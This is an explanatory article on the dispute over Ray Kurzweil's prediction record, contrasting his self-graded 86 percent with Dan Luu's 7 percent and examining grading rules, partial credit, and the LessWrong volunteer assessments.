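# Dan Luu's assessment of Ray Kurzweil's prediction track record

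## Kurzweil's score of 86 percent and Luu's score of 7 percent

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who has published predictions about technology with target dates since the 1980s. In October 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. In September 2022 Dan Luu, an engineer and essayist, graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7 percent correct. People quote each number as Kurzweil's accuracy rate, although each covers only some of his predictions.

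Kurzweil was known for his inventions before he was known for his forecasts. His biography at MIT Technology Review lists him as the principal inventor of the first CCD flatbed scanner, a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, and a music synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano. It also credits him with a "thirty-five-year track record of accurate predictions". He works at Google as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 he was also joining Subsense, a startup that aims to connect brains to computers using nanoparticles that the user snorts.

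Most of the predictions in dispute come from Kurzweil's books. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), which he wrote in the mid-1980s, he forecast a worldwide communications network and the defeat of the world chess champion by a computer. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has hundreds of predictions, grouped under the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expects a machine to pass a Turing test (to pass for human in conversation) by 2029 and the singularity to arrive around 2045, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). The singularity is his name for the time when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. All three books rely on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that measures of information technology grow exponentially because each generation of tools helps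 build the next.

### How Kurzweil counted

The 86 percent comes from Kurzweil's essay *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which he wrote partly to answer critics. After 2009 ended, commentators began checking his predictions for that year. Kurzweil thought many of the reviews were reasonable, but he accused a few critics of selection bias. One of them had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the others. Kurzweil responded by grading every prediction for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He went subject by subject, from computers and education to warfare and philosophy, over more than a hundred pages.

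Kurzweil divided the material into 147 predictions and judged 115 of them (78 percent) entirely correct by the end of 2009. He graded another 12 (8 percent) "essentially correct", meaning that they had not yet come true but he thought they were only a few years away. Together these make 127 of 147, or 86 percent. He called 17 of the remaining 20 partially correct and the other 3 wrong.

The essay also has chapters on predictions from *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, predictions for 2010 in *The Singularity Is Near*, and a set from *Library Journal*. None of these count toward the 86 percent, which covers only one book and one target year.

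*Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes an earlier count of the same book. In that count, Kurzweil found 108 predictions and put 102 of them, or 94 percent, in the top two grades.

| Kurzweil's grade | Earlier count (108) | 2010 essay (147) |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 (82%) | 115 (78%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12%) | 12 (8%) |
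| Partially correct | 3 (3%) | 17 (12%) |
| Ten years off | 2 (2%) | no such grade |
| Wrong | 1 (1%) | 3 (2%) |

The book had not changed between the two counts, so Kurzweil must have added statements he had passed over or split some he had counted as one. The totals do not show which. To his credit, the longer count is less flattering, because although most of the 39 extra items were graded "entirely correct", 14 were graded "partially correct". The predictions in a chapter are not numbered, so whoever counts them decides where one stops and the next begins, and the percentage depends on that decision as well as on the grading. Scoring Kurzweil is "a difficult and contentious exercise", according to the IEEE Spectrum article, and even his own two scores of the same book differ by eight points.

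### How the figure spread

Most readers learned of the 86 percent figure secondhand, not from Kurzweil's essay. An early and influential version appears in Big Think's *Why Ray Kurzweil's Predictions Are Right 86% of the Time*, published around the start of 2013. It credits "the 147 predictions that Kurzweil has made since the 1990's" with a "stunning 86% accuracy rate". This wrongly applies a score for his 2009 predictions to everything he had predicted in two decades, although the same 1999 book also had predictions for 2019, 2029 and 2099 that nobody could check yet. The article also leaves out that Kurzweil graded the predictions himself.

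Peter Diamandis then repeated the sentence almost word for word. He chairs the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions, and founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, so he was hardly neutral. Luu quotes Diamandis's version and treats his article as a main source of the claim.

Luu's description of that article seems to combine two articles. He gives its headline as *A Google Exec Just Claimed The Singularity Will Happen by 2029*, and its opening as a sentence about a futurist with a "high-hitting track record for accurate predictions". But that opening comes from a piece that ScienceAlert republished from the technology site Futurism. The original is Dom Galeon and Christianna Reedy's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (2017), in a summary on Kurzweil's own site. Diamandis did not write it, and it does not contain the sentence about 115 correct predictions.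 The ScienceAlert version states only that "Kurzweil claims an 86 percent accuracy rate", which makes clear that the rating was his own. Its headline also got the singularity date wrong. In Futurism's corrected version, *Kurzweil's Predictions*, the editors explain that Kurzweil's date was 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity.

The quotation is real, but the mix-up leaves some doubt about which of the two articles cited the list that Luu graded, and therefore about the date of the copy he used. This probably had little effect on his score, since the list summarised books that had been in print for years.

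Other coverage left out who had graded the predictions. In The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss*, Kurzweil's prediction rate simply "has been rated 86 per cent accurate". Kurzweil was more careful when Fortune (2017) asked him whether technology had kept pace with his predictions. He repeated the 86 percent, but said that the 147 predictions were about 2009 and that 78 percent had been right to the year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text from the University of Southern California, still cited the 86 percent, with the warning that some independent estimates are much lower.

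### Why Luu graded futurists

Luu assessed Kurzweil as part of a broader look at forecasting. He had been reading forecasts by people who want to know what problems humanity will face in ten to fifty years so that they can start work on them now, and he wondered how accurate such forecasts are. Almost nobody who makes them today has a record long enough to check, so he looked at older predictions whose dates had passed to find out which methods had worked. If a method had failed badly, readers would have grounds to distrust new forecasts that rely on it. Luu left most of the work of applying his findings to current forecasts for a later post.

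Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people who would suit a conclusion. He couldn't score many of them. John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler wrote too vaguely, and most of Jacque Fresco's predictions are about the too distant future. The summary at the top of Luu's post gives percentages for only three people from the list: Kurzweil at 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10 percent. By this measure Kurzweil is a typical futurist, and Luu is criticizing the whole group.

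Because nobody on the list did well, Luu added some better predictors for contrast, including the programmer Steve Yegge, whom he scored at about 50 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning 23 of 23 bets. Luu chose these people from memory and admits that this could introduce bias. He graded Kaku on roughly the first half of one book, Yegge on nine predictions from a single essay, and Kurzweil on a web page. With samples this uneven, the differences between 3, 7 and 10 percent are too small to rank anyone. The gap between those scores and Yegge's is harder to attribute to the samples, though Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead.

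### How Luu reached 7 percent

The web page was Wikipedia's bulleted summary of Kurzweil's predictions, arranged by date. Luu picked it because he believed Diamandis had cited it to support the 86 percent figure. He graded each bullet in an Internet Archive copy from around the time the article came out.

Scoring the list is a sensible way to check the citation. A list offered as evidence that a forecaster is right 86 percent of the time should score near 86 percent. Luu rated 59 predictions and found 4 correct, or 6.8 percent, which shows that the citation does not support the claim. But Kurzweil did not derive his figure from that list, so the low score does not show that his own count of the 147 predictions is wrong.

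Luu also gives a more generous figure. He had left out some bullets because they were too ill-defined to judge, and others because the overall rate was so low that he did not think them worth looking up. He says three of the omitted bullets could arguably count as correct, and adding them to both the numerator and the denominator gives 7 of 62, or 11.3 percent. Declining to look things up is not ideal, but it cannot have changed the result much, because only about seven bullets went unrated and the score would still be under 20 percent if all of them were correct.

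The predictions that the Wikipedia editors left off the list are a larger worry. Luu names several from memory. In 1999 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to exceed 100 years by 2019 and to reach 120 by 2029. In 2001 he expected that by 2011 remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year, so that on average people would stop getting closer to death. The predictions for 2011 and 2019 failed, and the one for 2029 is not yet due. The list also omits Kurzweil's correct prediction in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Luu grants that a survey of all the predictions would change the rate somewhat, but he thinks it "extremely implausible" that the rate would climb to 86 percent.

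### Two different sets of predictions

The two scores cover partly overlapping sets of predictions. Kurzweil's 86 percent covers only his predictions for 2009. The Wikipedia list that Luu looked at has roughly fifteen bullets for 2009, about forty for 2019, and about ten for 2010 or for earlier and vaguer dates such as "early 2000s", many of them from the 1990 book. The predictions for 2019 make up well over half of the list, and nobody could have graded them in 2010.

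Both sets cover 2009, but Kurzweil found 147 predictions in his material on that year, while the Wikipedia editors' summary has about a tenth as many. Some predictions appear in both, such as that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, but the summary must have left out many others. An encyclopedia editor has good reason to keep striking claims and drop dull ones, and dull claims come true more often, so the selection probably lowered Luu's score, though any estimate of how much would be a guess.

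By rough arithmetic, the predictions for 2019 account for a good part of the gap between the two scores, but not all of it. If Luu had marked every bullet for 2009 as correct and changed nothing else, his total would still have been about a third at most, because the predictions for 2019 did so badly. If all of his hits, including the three doubtful ones, had been predictions for 2009 (some were in fact for 2019), he would still have passed fewer than half of the bullets for that year, while Kurzweil gave himself 86 percent. The two men therefore also disagree about 2009 itself, and that disagreement must come either from the Wikipedia editors' choice of predictions or from the standards the two men used to grade them.

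## How the grading rules produce the gap

Kurzweil and Luu graded some of the same forecasts and seldom agreed. A few bullets on the Wikipedia list repeat items from the 147 predictions almost word for word. Others paraphrase them or give an older version of the forecast with an earlier date. The table gives Kurzweil's and Luu's verdicts on eleven forecasts that are similar enough to compare.

| Forecast | Kurzweil | Luu |
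|---|---|---|
| People use displays built into eyeglasses | Correct | No |
| Cables are disappearing | Correct | No |
| Interest in neural nets and genetic algorithms is growing | Correct | No |
| Computers come in the sizes of rings, pins, credit cards and books | Essentially correct | No |
| Telephones translate between languages | Essentially correct | No (older version) |
| Machines enable paraplegic people to walk | Correct | No (older version) |
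| Machines help blind people to read and navigate | Correct | No (older version) |
| Machines show deaf people what others are saying | Partially correct | No (older version) |
| A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second | Correct | Undefined |
| Research on reverse-engineering the brain has begun | Correct | Undefined |
| People give computers spoken commands | Partially correct | Yes |

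In the last row, Luu is more generous than Kurzweil because he graded a looser paraphrase of the prediction. The version he passed requires only that people can talk to their computers to give commands. The closest of Kurzweil's 147 predictions was that spoken-language interfaces would be "ubiquitous" by 2009, often with an animated character attached, and Kurzweil conceded that they were not.

Paraphrasing could also lower Kurzweil's score. The Wikipedia list says he predicted that most books would be read on screens. The closest item he graded is about "the majority of reading", and he marked it correct by counting e-mail, text messages and online research along with e-books. That prediction can be true even if most books are still read on paper. Some of the gap therefore comes from the list's wording rather than the grading rules.

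### How common is common

In many of the predictions, Kurzweil doesn't specify how many people will use a technology. In the 1999 book, computer displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", with a tiny laser projecting the image onto the retina. Kurzweil graded this correct because such displays existed. Microvision made them for military and other mobile uses, Brother and NEC were producing them in Japan, and the US Army's Stryker Brigade had used them for several years. He pointed out that he had never said they would be common.

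Luu grants that someone was using these displays, but he still marks the prediction wrong because pilots had head-mounted displays in 1999. If such limited uses count, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it. Excluding existing uses is a sensible way to test foresight, but the prediction's wording doesn't call for it. Luu says he grades predictions as written, and by that standard this one came true.

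John Rennie, the former *Scientific American* editor who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, makes a similar objection to Kurzweil's prediction, in a 2005 talk, that computers would disappear by 2010. The prediction was false if taken literally. It could also be taken loosely to mean that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, but that had already happened by the time of the talk, because Treo and BlackBerry smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

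The grade for Kurzweil's forecast about paraplegic people depends on the word "introduced". He wrote that computer-controlled devices enabling them to walk and climb stairs would "have been introduced" by 2009. His examples are the iBot, a wheelchair that climbs stairs, a Japanese robotic suit called HAL, and an exoskeleton that Berkeley Bionics unveiled in October 2010. He admits that the iBot was not in widespread use. Luu allows that some prototype may have existed, but says that nothing of the kind was "meaningfully deployed" even in 2022. Kurzweil's grade looks generous even if a single product is enough. The iBot does not enable anyone to walk and the exoskeleton came after the deadline, so only HAL could count.

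Kurzweil has the stronger argument about cables. He had written that cables "are disappearing" and that printers, microphones and other components communicate wirelessly over short distances. He graded this correct because Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading, and noted that he had not said the cables would be gone. Luu disagrees because even in 2022 cables had not come close to disappearing and wireless peripherals generally worked poorly. His objection addresses a different claim. The Wikipedia list has a separate bullet for 2019 in which the cables "have almost completely disappeared", so the bullet for 2009 must describe an earlier stage. The 2009 prediction is still flawed, because almost any decline would satisfy it.

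When a prediction has a threshold, Kurzweil tends to set it low. He predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be "commonly used", and graded this correct because most chips made for miniature sensors and for digital cameras were stacked. In an earlier reply to a critic, which Rennie quotes, he claimed more broadly that "many if not most" semiconductors were three-dimensional. Rennie calls them a niche product and cites a 2008 market survey that projected they would make up about 25 percent of memory chips by 2015, and about 6 percent of the rest of the market. Kurzweil himself quotes a forecast of 6 percent by 2015 for the most advanced kind.

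Luu and Kurzweil also differ on which population a prediction covers. Luu takes "most people" and "all students" to mean people worldwide, so he fails a 2019 prediction that most people own more than one PC, though he thinks it was probably true of the wealthiest tenth in rich countries. Kurzweil usually relies on American figures. His evidence that students "of all ages" typically have their own computer is a survey in which 97 percent of college undergraduates had one.

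### Bundled predictions

A bundled prediction combines several claims in one graded item, and under a strict reading all of them must hold. The clearest case is the prediction of personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu found only the book-sized part true and marked the whole prediction wrong, because it "is an 'and' and not an 'or'".

Kurzweil called the same forecast essentially correct. He mentioned book-sized computers, the iPod nano, which was not much larger than a credit card, and a computer worn on the wrist, but none the size of a ring. He also graded the forecast more leniently even though his original wording was stricter, requiring a high-resolution display on every size, a condition the Wikipedia editors left out.

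Kurzweil sometimes lets different devices satisfy different parts of one prediction. He predicted that each student would have a thin tablet weighing less than a pound, with a very high-resolution display suitable for reading, and he graded this essentially correct. Students owned computers, though many of these were laptops. Smartphones weighed less than a pound. The new iPad had the right shape and screen, but it weighed a pound and a half and went on sale in 2010. No single device he discussed matched the whole description. Luu doesn't allow devices to be combined this way when he grades a prediction for 2019 about glasses that can overlay information, place virtual objects in a room or block out the real world entirely. He says no partly because each use needs a different device.

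The grade for a bundled prediction can depend on one half of it, as with the forecast about blind people. In the Wikipedia bullet, they read text and find their way using machines that visually recognize their surroundings. Luu's answer is "Not in 2010". Since 2008, Kurzweil's own company had been selling a phone that read printed pages and signs aloud, so the first half was true. Kurzweil's main evidence for the second half is satellite navigation, which does not recognize anything visually. He could grade both halves correct because he had divided them into separate items and his 1999 wording for the second required only GPS.

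Splitting predictions helped Kurzweil elsewhere too. He had predicted that virtually all communication would be digital and encrypted, with keys available to government authorities. This prediction fails if graded as a whole, but Kurzweil split it in two and graded the first part "partially correct" and the second "correct", so he gained a correct prediction. Splitting is a defensible way to give credit for what was right, but he did not do it consistently. He did not split one long prediction about intelligent assistants, although it includes a poll on users' preferences and two popular characters, a waitress named Maggie and a stripper named Michelle. He graded that one partially correct, which adds nothing to the 86 percent.

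Kurzweil predicted "increasing interest" by 2009 in both neural nets, which are programs loosely modeled on networks of brain cells, and genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating evolution. He graded himself correct, citing as an example Wolfram Alpha, a service he describes as computing answers from structured data. This is weak evidence of interest in either technique. Luu marks the prediction wrong because it joins the two with "and", but adds that it would have been wrong with "or" as well. He dates the surge of interest in neural nets to 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet appeared.

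### Late arrivals

Translating telephones are one of the late arrivals that Kurzweil graded "essentially correct". He had written that by 2009 people would commonly use them for many language pairs. He had been demonstrating a prototype since 2008, and in October 2009 an iPhone app called Jibbigo began to translate speech between Spanish and English. In 2010 he predicted that such apps would become more popular that year and the next, so his grade rests partly on a new forecast.

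More time would not have changed Luu's mind about telephone translation, because he objects to its quality as well as its date. He graded an older version of the prediction, which the list dates to the "early 2000s". He describes the technology as "basically hopeless in 2010" and good enough to help a tourist get around in 2022.

Another late prediction was that supercomputers would reach 20 quadrillion calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate of the capacity of the human brain. IBM's Roadrunner could do a little more than one quadrillion, and IBM was building a 20-quadrillion machine, Sequoia, due to start running in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". But to anyone who expects capacity to double every year, a twentyfold shortfall is a delay of a little over four years, which helps to explain why Kurzweil thought the miss was minor.

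His tolerance stopped somewhat short of ten years. He had predicted intelligent roads on which long-distance drivers could let the car take over and relax. He marked this "wrong (about ten years off)", although Google's self-driving cars had already covered 140,000 miles. He also marked wrong his prediction that people would create most text by speaking, though he thought it might plausibly come true within ten years. These look like the two predictions he had labeled "ten years off" in his earlier count.

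Kurzweil defends his leniency with a bet. In 2002 he and the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under detailed rules they negotiated. The money, with interest, goes to a foundation of the winner's choice. Kapor wins only if no computer passes by the deadline, so he cannot win for another three years, while Kurzweil wins if one passes before then.

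In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, an AI character named Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, so Kapor wins the bet. But Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was right, since by his account Kapor thinks a machine will take centuries to pass, if one ever does.

This is a good argument about the Turing test. People learn something important from a thirty-year forecast that misses by four years, especially if most experts expected nothing of the kind. The argument is much weaker for a ten-year forecast that downloads would replace discs, another of the twelve "essentially correct" items, because few people in 1999 can have thought that would take centuries. Kurzweil also argues that he specified decades, not years, but the passage that Rennie quotes from the book begins "It is now 2009."

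An error of a few years also matters a great deal given Kurzweil's own reason for making forecasts. He says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his products to suit the world as it would be when he finished them. Rennie argues that a business that had planned around automated drivers or widespread speech translation on Kurzweil's schedule could have been in trouble.

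Still, lateness explains little of the gap between the two scores. If all twelve "essentially correct" predictions count as misses, Kurzweil's score for himself falls from 127 of 147 (86 percent) to 115 of 147 (78 percent), which is still far above the 7 percent Luu gives him.

The eight points cover only the predictions that Kurzweil acknowledged were late. Some of his "correct" grades also rely on products from 2010. He predicted that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, and he graded this correct while conceding that most American carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. One of his examples is Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010. A strict grader would downgrade some of these predictions too, though it is hard to say how many without going through all 115.

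### Undefined terms

Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. He graded this correct by adding up the prices of the parts. An Nvidia graphics card that reached 0.9 trillion cost about $500, and the rest of the computer cost about another $500. A similarly priced ATI card reached 2 trillion. These are peak speeds, and graphics cards come near them only on work that they can split into many parallel pieces.

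Luu accepts that the prediction was "technically true" but marks it undefined, because Kurzweil did not specify the kind of calculation and people who know computers do not take peak figures seriously as a measure of performance. Luu's score excludes undefined predictions. This is harsh on Kurzweil, whose prediction named a price and a number and was right about both on an ordinary reading.

Luu also set aside as too vague the prediction that research had begun on reverse-engineering the brain using scans of dead and living brains. Kurzweil graded it correct and cited IBM's work on brain-like computers, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland and an atlas of the mouse brain. The prediction is very modest, but it is hard to see how it could be false. Luu's rule keeps empty claims from raising the score, and it also removes some that came true.

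Kurzweil's method has the opposite weakness, because he could choose a definition after he knew the outcome. He graded "at least half of all transactions are conducted on-line" correct largely by counting trades in currencies, stocks and bonds. Someone thinking of ordinary shopping would probably have graded it wrong. He also found that most portable computers had no keyboards, which is true if cameras and music players count as portable computers. He supported this by quoting his fuller description of devices that make phone calls, access the Web, monitor the body and give directions, but few cameras did any of that in 2009.

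### Selected misses and convenient readings

Kurzweil complained of selection bias before he had finished the essay. When the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong, Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108, by his count at the time. He also asked for reviews without "myopic interpretations" of his words. The complaint is fair, since a list of seven misses can't establish a success rate. It applies less to Luu, who did not choose the bullets.

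Rennie thinks the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". He notices that Kurzweil often joins a plainly true statement to one that is slightly off. For example, personal computers did come in many shapes and sizes by 2009, but Kurzweil predicted in the same sentence that they would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry. Rennie also finds it hard to reconcile Kurzweil's dislike of literal readings with "lawyerly defenses" that depend on exact wording.

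Kurzweil's essay supports Luu on this point. For eyeglass displays and cables, Kurzweil insists that critics judge him by exactly what he wrote. For computers embedded in clothing, he asks for a "reasonable interpretation" under which a phone in a shirt pocket counts, and he gives the example of a jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. He is similarly lenient with his prediction that bioengineered treatments had reduced the toll from cancer, which he graded correct because the American death rate from cancer fell from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007. But he names better imaging as a major reason for the fall, and says that the effects of the new gene-based drugs would appear only in later statistics.

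Kurzweil did not mark a prediction correct every time its wording allowed it. He had predicted that a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" would pass a trillion dollars in market value. He meant Microsoft, which was worth about a quarter of that in 2010. PetroChina had briefly reached a trillion in 2007, and Kurzweil joked that Beijing is also west of the Mississippi, but he marked the prediction wrong because he had not been thinking of foreign companies.

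### Inconsistent grades

Neither Luu nor Kurzweil applied his own rules consistently. Kurzweil's 147 predictions include two versions of the claim that people would create most text by speaking, and he graded one partially correct and the other wrong. He also graded real-time speech translation twice, citing the same iPhone app both times, and called it essentially correct under communication and correct under disabilities.

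Luu grades predictions containing "and" inconsistently. He fails the prediction for 2019 that neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use, commenting only on the "and". But he passes another prediction for 2019, that translating machines are much better and that people routinely use them in conversation. He explains that translation had obviously improved since 1999 but does not discuss whether people routinely used it, though by his own rule that half should have mattered too.

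Luu is also inconsistent about how many users a technology needs. One prediction for 2019 is that deaf people will use glasses that turn speech into text, and that cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, will be widely used. Luu grades this "Yes?" because "it isn't the case that no one was using these", and he remarks that the part about implants was arguably already true in 1999. Some people were also using eyeglass displays, but he had failed that prediction for 2009 because a version existed in 1999.

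Luu grades some predictions by their literal wording and others by their spirit. He passes the prediction about spoken commands because they were technically possible in 2009, although he thinks they fall short of what Kurzweil had in mind. He fails the prediction for 2019 that computers would make their own art and music because the reality was not close in spirit, although he allows that the prediction was "maybe arguably technically true".

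These slips do not all favor one side, and a few of them can change the score noticeably because it includes only four hits. If Luu had passed the eyeglass displays, the cables and the computer artists, Kurzweil would have had 7 hits out of 59, or 12 percent. Adding the trillion calculations and the brain research as hits would have raised the score to 9 of 61, or 15 percent. If Luu had instead failed the translating machines and the glasses for deaf people, the score would have dropped to 2 of 59, or 3 percent.

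## What other graders found

Volunteers have also graded the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They gave Kurzweil much lower marks than he gave himself, but their marks for his 2009 predictions were far higher than Luu's. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organized two rounds of grading on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The first round covered the book's predictions for 2009, and the second covered those for 2019.

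### Armstrong's two studies

Armstrong was dissatisfied with the accuracy ratings he had found online. He began by grading ten randomly chosen predictions himself (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013), and judged five of them true to some extent, four false to some extent and one unclassifiable. He didn't want to rely on a single grader, so he recruited volunteers from LessWrong and from a Reddit forum about the future. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up submitted grades.

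Armstrong divided the 2009 material into 172 statements, 25 more than Kurzweil had counted. The volunteers graded each statement 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false). Armstrong published his instructions in a companion *Assessing Kurzweil* post. They were stricter than Kurzweil's rules in some ways and looser than Luu's in others. Volunteers had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a vague word such as "routinely", and they were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. But a statement could pass if it had come true by 2011, and it usually had to be true only of the United States.

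The nine volunteers made 531 assessments, or about three per statement. They graded 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, grading 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the Youtopia result less weight because those volunteers could choose which statements to grade and could see one another's answers.

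In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), he asked them to ignore the pandemic, which had made some of Kurzweil's forecasts about remote learning look better. He received 3,078 assessments from 34 people, 24 of whom graded every statement.

| Grade | Predictions for 2009 (nine volunteers) | Predictions for 2019 (34 volunteers) |
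|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The volunteers were unanimous on only five of the statements about 2019. They called these five false, and each was about virtual reality or three-dimensional images.

After the first study, Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". In their paper, Armstrong and colleagues call 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. One was that people would harvest idle computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain.

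The figure depends heavily on partial credit. If only "true" counts, Kurzweil scores 27 percent for 2009 in the first study, still about four times Luu's score. Under the same rule he scores 12 percent for 2019, much closer to Luu's 4 of 59 (about 7 percent), as expected, since most of the Wikipedia list is about 2019.

### Karnofsky's reading and Luu's objections

Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), used both studies to answer people who doubt that anyone can say much about the distant future. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He noted that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were graded true about as often as false, but those for 2019 were graded false almost three times as often as true. He put Kurzweil's record somewhere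 between "mediocre" and "fine".

Luu concluded from the same data that perhaps 3 percent of the predictions for 2019 were true. Part of the difference is that Karnofsky counts "weakly true" as a success. Luu thinks a strict reading would count anything less than "true" as a miss, which cuts the successes for 2019 from 24 percent of the grades to 12. The figure rises to 13 percent if the "cannot decide" grades are left out, as Luu left undefined predictions out of his own score.

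Luu has a more basic objection to the 12 percent. Armstrong pooled the votes on all the statements, so 12 percent is the share of votes that were "true", not the share of predictions that came true. If ten people grade ten statements and a tenth of their votes are "true", all ten may have agreed that one statement was true, or each may have picked a different one. Luu calls such a number nonsensical. That goes too far, since it does show how a typical volunteer graded a typical statement, but he is right that it can't be read as a success rate.

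Luu also complains that volunteers chose which statements to skip. This matters less than he suggests. In the 2020 study, only four of the 34 volunteers skipped any, and Armstrong found that excluding those four did not change the results to two significant figures. In the 2013 study, each volunteer worked down a separate randomized list, and *Assessing Kurzweil* records only three departures from the order. Luu's description of that study is also slightly inaccurate. He counts eight graders and 506 ratings, and says that Armstrong graded every prediction, but a volunteer named Olivia Schaefer did that.

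He is more convincing when he says that the 2013 data are sparse. Three grades are too few to settle whether a statement came true, and by his count two people supplied more than half of all the grades. But they don't seem to have distorted the overall result, since the percentages moved by about one point when Armstrong gave each of the nine volunteers equal weight.

Finally, Luu doubts that votes by LessWrong readers are worth much, because popular comments on such forums are often plainly wrong. In September 2022, a LessWrong member pointed out in reply that nearly half of the 2020 graders had let Armstrong publish their names, so anyone who doubts their judgment can look up what they have written. The member agreed with Luu that it was a mistake to defer to the votes at all.

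### Four ways to average the grades

Calculating a share of predictions from the pooled votes requires combining the grades for each statement into a single verdict. Luu called a statement true if its mean grade rounded to 1, and only three of the 105 statements passed. He acknowledged that other averages could be defended, and the LessWrong member calculated several. The member also found that the counts were the same with and without nine graders who had left substantial gaps in their answers.

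| Rule for calling a statement true | Statements that pass | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean below 1.5 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Median of 1 | 6 | 5.7% |
| Mean below 2 | 8 | 7.6% |
| Mode (most common grade) of 1 | 14 | 13.3% |

The strictest rule passes less than a quarter as many statements as the loosest one because the rules treat dissent differently. If 21 of the 25 graders who remained after the nine were removed grade a statement 1 and the other four grade it 5, the mean is 1.64 and the statement fails Luu's test. Those four may have read the statement differently or had the facts wrong. The median, the middle grade when all the grades are put in order, stays at 1 as long as at least 13 of the 25 choose it. The mode is looser still, since it can be 1 with as few as six votes if the other 19 are spread evenly enough over the remaining grades.

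Disagreement among graders pulls the mean toward the middle of the scale, so averaging produces fewer clearly false statements as well as fewer clearly true ones. Luu doesn't discuss the effect on false statements. More than half of the individual grades were "false", but by his count only 32 of the 105 statements (30 percent) had a mean of 4.5 or higher. Another 70 were in between. When he treats everything except "true" as false, all 70 become misses, including some that most graders may have thought were true.

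The most common grade for the statement about cochlear implants was 1, but enough people graded it 4 or 5 to bring the mean to about 2.5, apparently because graders disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. The statement is a miss by the test Luu applied to Armstrong's data, although the matching item on the Wikipedia list is one of the four hits in his own grading.

The median is probably the best of these rules, since it requires about half of the graders to call a statement plainly true and a few unusual answers can't change the result. It gives about 6 percent, close to Luu's result for the Wikipedia list. The LessWrong member reviewed the 14 statements that counted as true under the mode and considered eight of them true, which is between 7 and 8 percent of the 105. So Luu's 3 percent is too low and the pooled 12 percent is on the high side, but on a strict reading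 the predictions for 2019 did badly under every rule.

### The same passages, divided differently

Armstrong's volunteers seem to disagree with Luu about the two statements for 2019 that they rated best. The top statement, with a mean rating of 1.3, was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." The second, at 1.4, was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political and social issue. The Wikipedia list has an item on each subject, and Luu marked both wrong.

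The two items on the underclass are different predictions. The Wikipedia list says the basic needs of the underclass are met, and Luu answers that this isn't true even in some rich countries, such as the United States. The source of that item must be the book's next sentence, which a reader quotes in the discussion below *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Kurzweil writes that "there is sufficient prosperity to provide basic necessities" without much strain on the economy, while old arguments about responsibility and opportunity go on. He was predicting that society could afford to meet these needs but that people would still be arguing about whether it should. Luu graded the Wikipedia wording correctly, but Kurzweil hadn't predicted that the needs would be met.

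The privacy item is a better match, and here the disagreement does come from how the passage was divided. The Wikipedia editors combined privacy and encryption with a claim that public places and workplaces are monitored everywhere to prevent violence, with all actions recorded permanently. Luu objected that such monitoring existed only in some public spaces in some countries, so the whole prediction failed. Armstrong's volunteers graded the privacy sentence by itself. It also included the claim that "practically every move" of each individual is stored in a database somewhere, and a strict grader might have objected to that too. If Luu had passed both items, Kurzweil's score would have risen from 4 to 6 of 59, or 10 percent.

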